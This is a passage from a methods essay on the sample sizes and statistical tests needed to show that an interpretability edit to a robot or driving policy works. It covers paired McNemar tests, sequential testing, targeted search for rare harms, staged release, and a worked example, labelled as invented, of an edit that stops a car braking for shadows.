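| Detect a halving of a 1% collision rate | 4,700 per policy |
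| Detect a halving of a 0.1% collision rate | 47,000 per policy |
| Show that a failure rate is below about 1% | 300 with no failure |
| Show that a failure rate is below about 0.1% | 3,000 with no failure |

The last two rows use the following calculation. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent rollouts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 rollouts without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. They don't show that the edit improved anything, because the unedited policy might also have had no failures.

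Many robot studies use between 10 and 60 rollouts per policy, which is enough to find a very large effect and little else.

### What pairing saves

Some starts are harder than others. If both policies face the same ones, neither gets an easier set by chance, and only the pairs with different outcomes tell us which policy is better. Let f be the number of starts that the edit fixes and k the number it breaks. McNemar's test asks how often a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven:

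p = 2 · Σ C(f + k, i) / 2^(f+k), summed over i from 0 to the smaller of f and k

C(f + k, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs from f + k, and p is capped at 1. If an edit fixes nine starts and breaks three, p is 0.15, so the result could easily be chance. Abbas and Seraj's split of 81 to 2 gives a p of about 7 × 10⁻²². *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) applies this version of the test to paired trials on real robots when fewer than 25 pairs differ, and uses a standard approximation otherwise.

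How much pairing reduces the number of trials needed depends on q, the share of pairs whose two outcomes differ. Detecting a change of d takes about 7.85q/d² pairs. For a fall from 90% to 80%, if the outcomes within each pair were independent, q would be 0.26 and the test would need about 200 pairs, so pairing would not reduce the number of trials. If only 12% of pairs differ, about 95 pairs are enough.

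In practice the saving can be disappointing. The rates that Sheng and colleagues report for the hammer task imply that two runs of the same policy from the same seed ended differently about 40% of the time. Two unrelated runs would differ about 50% of the time, so pairing saved only about a fifth of the rollouts. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* gives a formula for the variance of the measured difference that explains this:

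variance = 2[(1 − s)σ² + B/J] / K

K is the number of starts per policy, J is the number of trials from each start, and s is the share of starts that both policies use. σ² measures how much difficulty varies between starts, and B measures how much outcomes vary when a policy repeats the same start. Testing both policies from the same starts removes σ² but leaves B. In the hammer task, σ² was about 0.05 and B was about 0.20.

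The randomness had different sources in the two studies. Sheng and colleagues traced theirs entirely to the policy's random sampling. When they fixed the sampling too, three repeats of 100 starts agreed every time. They left it random in the main test because a deployed policy would also be random. Abbas and Seraj fixed the seeds, but the unedited policy still placed a butter box correctly in 14 of 16 rollouts the first time and 8 of the same 16 the second. They suspect the cause is small differences in how the graphics processors run the simulation. An edit made between those two runs would have appeared to do serious damage.

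McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026), which compares language-model agents, warns that pairs from different seeds on the same task may not be independent. Running ten tasks with 50 seeds each gives 500 pairs but only ten tasks, and an edit that happens to suit one task could improve 50 pairs at once. Sheng and colleagues ran each seed three times, so they based their conclusions on intervals that treat the repeats of each seed as a group.

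### Stopping early

A team that checks its results after every rollout and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will report false gains much more than 5% of the time. Even five evenly spaced checks raise the risk to about 14%. Sequential tests allow repeated checks without this problem.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test for comparing two robot policies by success rate. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP divides a 5% risk of a false result among them. With a maximum of 500, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the allowed risk. Before the trials begin, STEP calculates which pairs of success counts would differ enough to justify stopping after each trial.

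In a towel-folding task, one robot policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. Policies with closer success rates need more trials. On another task, with success rates of 59% and 68%, 100 trials per policy were not enough for a decision, and an estimated maximum of about 500 would be needed. STEP treats the two policies' results as independent, so it doesn't use the extra information available when both policies start from the same conditions.

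Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to partial credit, where a robot that finishes half the task scores 0.5. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence score X of 1 and updates it after each pair of rollouts:

X ← X · [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier results. The new policy counts as better once X reaches 20. If it is no better, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If ξ stays at 0.5 and scores are only 0 or 1, each start that the edit fixes multiplies X by 1.5, and each start that it breaks halves X. Eight fixed starts are then enough if none are broken, and ten are needed if one is broken.

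On five real-robot tasks, N-SCORE finished after 286 rollouts when it used partial credit, compared with 388 when it used success alone and 500 under the original fixed plan. But partial credit measures progress, so a team testing a safety fix would need a separate score for harm, and the harm may be too rare for early stopping to help much.

### What Certified Interventional Fidelity guarantees

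Interpretability researchers also tend to check results as they arrive and then look harder where an explanation seems weak. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that remain valid when they do this. The researcher specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. The method then estimates the average score, with an interval that has a 95% chance of containing the true average at every sample size simultaneously. It can also compare two explanations on the same inputs and interventions.

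The guarantee covers only the declared distributions. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half of the units in one layer of a digit-recognition network and tested how often the smaller network still agreed with the original when he swapped internal values between images. The estimated agreement was 99% when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% when the chance was 50%. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without the swap rate.

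His experiments used single passes through two networks, the digit classifier and GPT-2 small, so they provide grade 2 evidence. The mathematics would also work for rollouts if each whole episode counted as one observation. The inputs would be the starting conditions and seeds, the intervention would be the locked edit, and the score could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A valid interval for collisions on dry roads would still guarantee nothing about snowy roads or a stronger version of the edit.

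### Finding rare harms

Testing from random starts is inefficient for harms that occur once in thousands of rollouts. A team can instead search for scenarios that cause failures, for example by varying when a pedestrian steps out until the car hits them. This can prove that a failure exists, but the share of failures among such scenarios isn't the failure rate on the road. Also, if the team searches only for scenarios where the edited policy crashes, the unedited one will look better on them even if the two are equally safe. The team can avoid this by choosing scenarios by their description, or by searching against both policies and then testing on fresh variations.

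The importance weights from the previous section can also correct for oversampling dangerous scenarios. Here each result gets the weight

w = (how often the scenario occurs in use) / (how often the test samples it)

Suppose one route in 1,000 includes a pedestrian stepping out of deep shade, and the policy hits the pedestrian in 20% of those cases. Ordinary testing would produce one such collision per 5,000 routes. If half of the test routes are ordinary driving and half are shaded crossings, 1,000 routes will include about 100 of these collisions. Weighting each collision by about 0.002 corrects for the extra shaded crossings and gives the correct overall rate of 0.02%.

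Asiaee uses the same kind of mixture. If a share α of the tests comes from the targeted sampler and the rest from the declared distribution, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). But in the example, ordinary results count almost double, so rates for common failures become less precise. In his experiments, a sampler that learned from past failures needed a median of 3,800 samples to certify a high agreement score, against 1,217 for plain random sampling. It was also no faster at showing that a poor explanation was poor (118 samples against 88). Failures were common in that second experiment, so the result is weak evidence about rare ones.

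Calculating the weights also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs in use. If shaded crossings are ten times as common as the team assumed, the estimated harm from them is ten times too low. A search can also find harms only in the kinds of scenario it can generate.

### Releasing the policy in stages

For a car, the first stage could be a shadow test, in which the edited policy computes commands on real roads while the old policy drives. A shadow test provides only grade 2 evidence. Next, a few cars could use the edited policy with safety drivers, and then a larger fleet could use it in the tested conditions. Some cars should keep the old policy throughout, so that the effect of a change in weather or traffic isn't mistaken for an effect of the edit.

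The team should write the stopping rule before the release, because people may be tempted to explain away an incident once it has happened. Suppose a minor harm is acceptable on 1% of trips but not on 2%. The team starts with a score of 1, doubles it after every trip with an incident, and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after every other trip. It withdraws the edit if the score reaches 20. Six incidents in the first 100 trips would bring the score to about 25, and five would bring it to about 12. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of ever withdrawing the edit by mistake is at most 5%. For serious injuries, the team should stop after the first one and investigate.

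### From claim to verdict: a car that brakes for shadows

This example and its numbers are invented. A driving policy sometimes brakes hard for shadows, and cars behind run into it. An SAE feature is active in shade, and amplifying it causes braking. A team claims that removing the feature will cut the share of dry daytime city routes with a collision from 2% to 1%. The team also requires that route completion fall by no more than 2 points and that the car not hit more pedestrians.

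Offline, the edit removes most of the false braking and leaves braking for visible pedestrians intact. The team then has the edited policy drive in simulation and examines the frames where the feature would have been most active. People standing in shade appear in 9% of them, compared with 1% in the recordings, because the edited car no longer slows down before it reaches the shade. The team therefore applies the edit only when a separate detector reports nobody within 40 metres. It tests the new version by having it drive in the same scenarios, finds people in 1% of the frames where the edit is active, and makes no further changes to it.

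Based on pilot runs, the team expects 2% of pairs to differ in whether a collision occurs, so about 1,600 pairs are enough to detect a halving of the collision rate. It runs 2,000 new routes with reactive traffic. Because of the earlier warning, it also prepares 400 scenes in which a pedestrian steps out of shade.

| Policy | Needless hard braking | Any collision | Route completed | Pedestrian hit in shaded scenes |
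|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 240 | 40 | 1,840 | 12 |
| Unedited, second run | 236 | 42 | 1,836 | 13 |
| SAE inserted, no edit | 251 | 43 | 1,825 | 14 |
| Random edit of equal size | 233 | 44 | 1,819 | 15 |
| Feature halved | 158 | 35 | 1,842 | 19 |
| Feature removed | 84 | 31 | 1,846 | 31 |
| Fine-tuned on corrected examples | 97 | 30 | 1,848 | 13 |

The edit reduces needless braking. It fixes 170 routes and breaks 14. The weaker version has about half the effect, and the random edit has almost none. The edit also does little or no harm to route completion, since the 95% interval excludes a loss of more than about 1 point.

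The test doesn't support the claim that the edit reduces collisions, though a real benefit is possible. The edit prevents collisions on 22 routes and causes them on 13, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The interval for the change in collision rate runs from a reduction of 1 percentage point to an increase of 0.1 points.

The results in the shaded scenes rule out a release. The edited car hits 22 pedestrians that the unedited car avoids, and avoids only three that the unedited car hits (p = 0.0002). The detector misses some people in deep shade, and the edit then removes the braking that would have protected them. If one route in 1,000 contains such a scene, the edit adds about one pedestrian collision per 21,000 routes, so testing on the 2,000 ordinary routes alone would almost certainly not have revealed the increase.

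The team can report that the feature causes most of the needless braking in these conditions, but it can't claim a safety gain. Fine-tuning reduces the braking almost as much as the edit does, without a noticeable increase in pedestrian collisions. That makes it the better candidate for further work, although its effect on collisions is also uncertain. If the team revises the edit instead, it will need new routes and new shaded scenes for the next final test, because the results from the current ones will have informed the revision.

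Abbas and Seraj found a case where an edit changed the behavior it targeted without clearly improving task success. In a task with three cubes, π0.5 often closed its empty gripper above a stack of two. The edit cut these mistaken closures from 73 to 5 in the development rollouts, but successes there rose only from 16 to 17 of 32. On new starts, they rose from 35 to 39 of 64. The robot still couldn't place the third cube precisely enough.

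### Does this cost too much?

Even a small laboratory can manage seven comparison arms when measuring ordinary task success. The OpenVLA test mentioned in the previous section took 100 hours for 2,500 rollouts. At that pace, 128 pairs would take about ten hours, and seven arms with 128 rollouts each would take about 36. The reconstruction and random edits could also run mainly in simulation, leaving robot time for the edited policy, the unedited policy and the best simple remedy.

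Rejecting weak versions of a fix early saves more rollouts. Abbas and Seraj dropped several simpler versions of their edit after offline replay, before running any rollouts. For the policies that remain, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) offers a ranking method that limits the risk of any wrong ranking. The method chooses which policy to run next and can use simulation results to decide which comparisons to prioritise. Poor simulation results make it slower but don't weaken the guarantee. It needed up to 50% fewer robot rollouts than existing methods with similar guarantees.

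The objection is much stronger for rare harms. Detecting a halving of a 1% collision rate takes about 9,400 rollouts across two policies, or 376 hours at the same pace, and a 0.1% rate takes ten times as long. Simulation and targeted scenarios can reduce the number of rollouts, but they rely on assumptions about the simulator and about how common each scenario is. A team that can't run a test that large can still publish a narrower result, for example that an edit reduces needless braking in simulation. Other researchers can use that result without trusting an untested claim about collisions.
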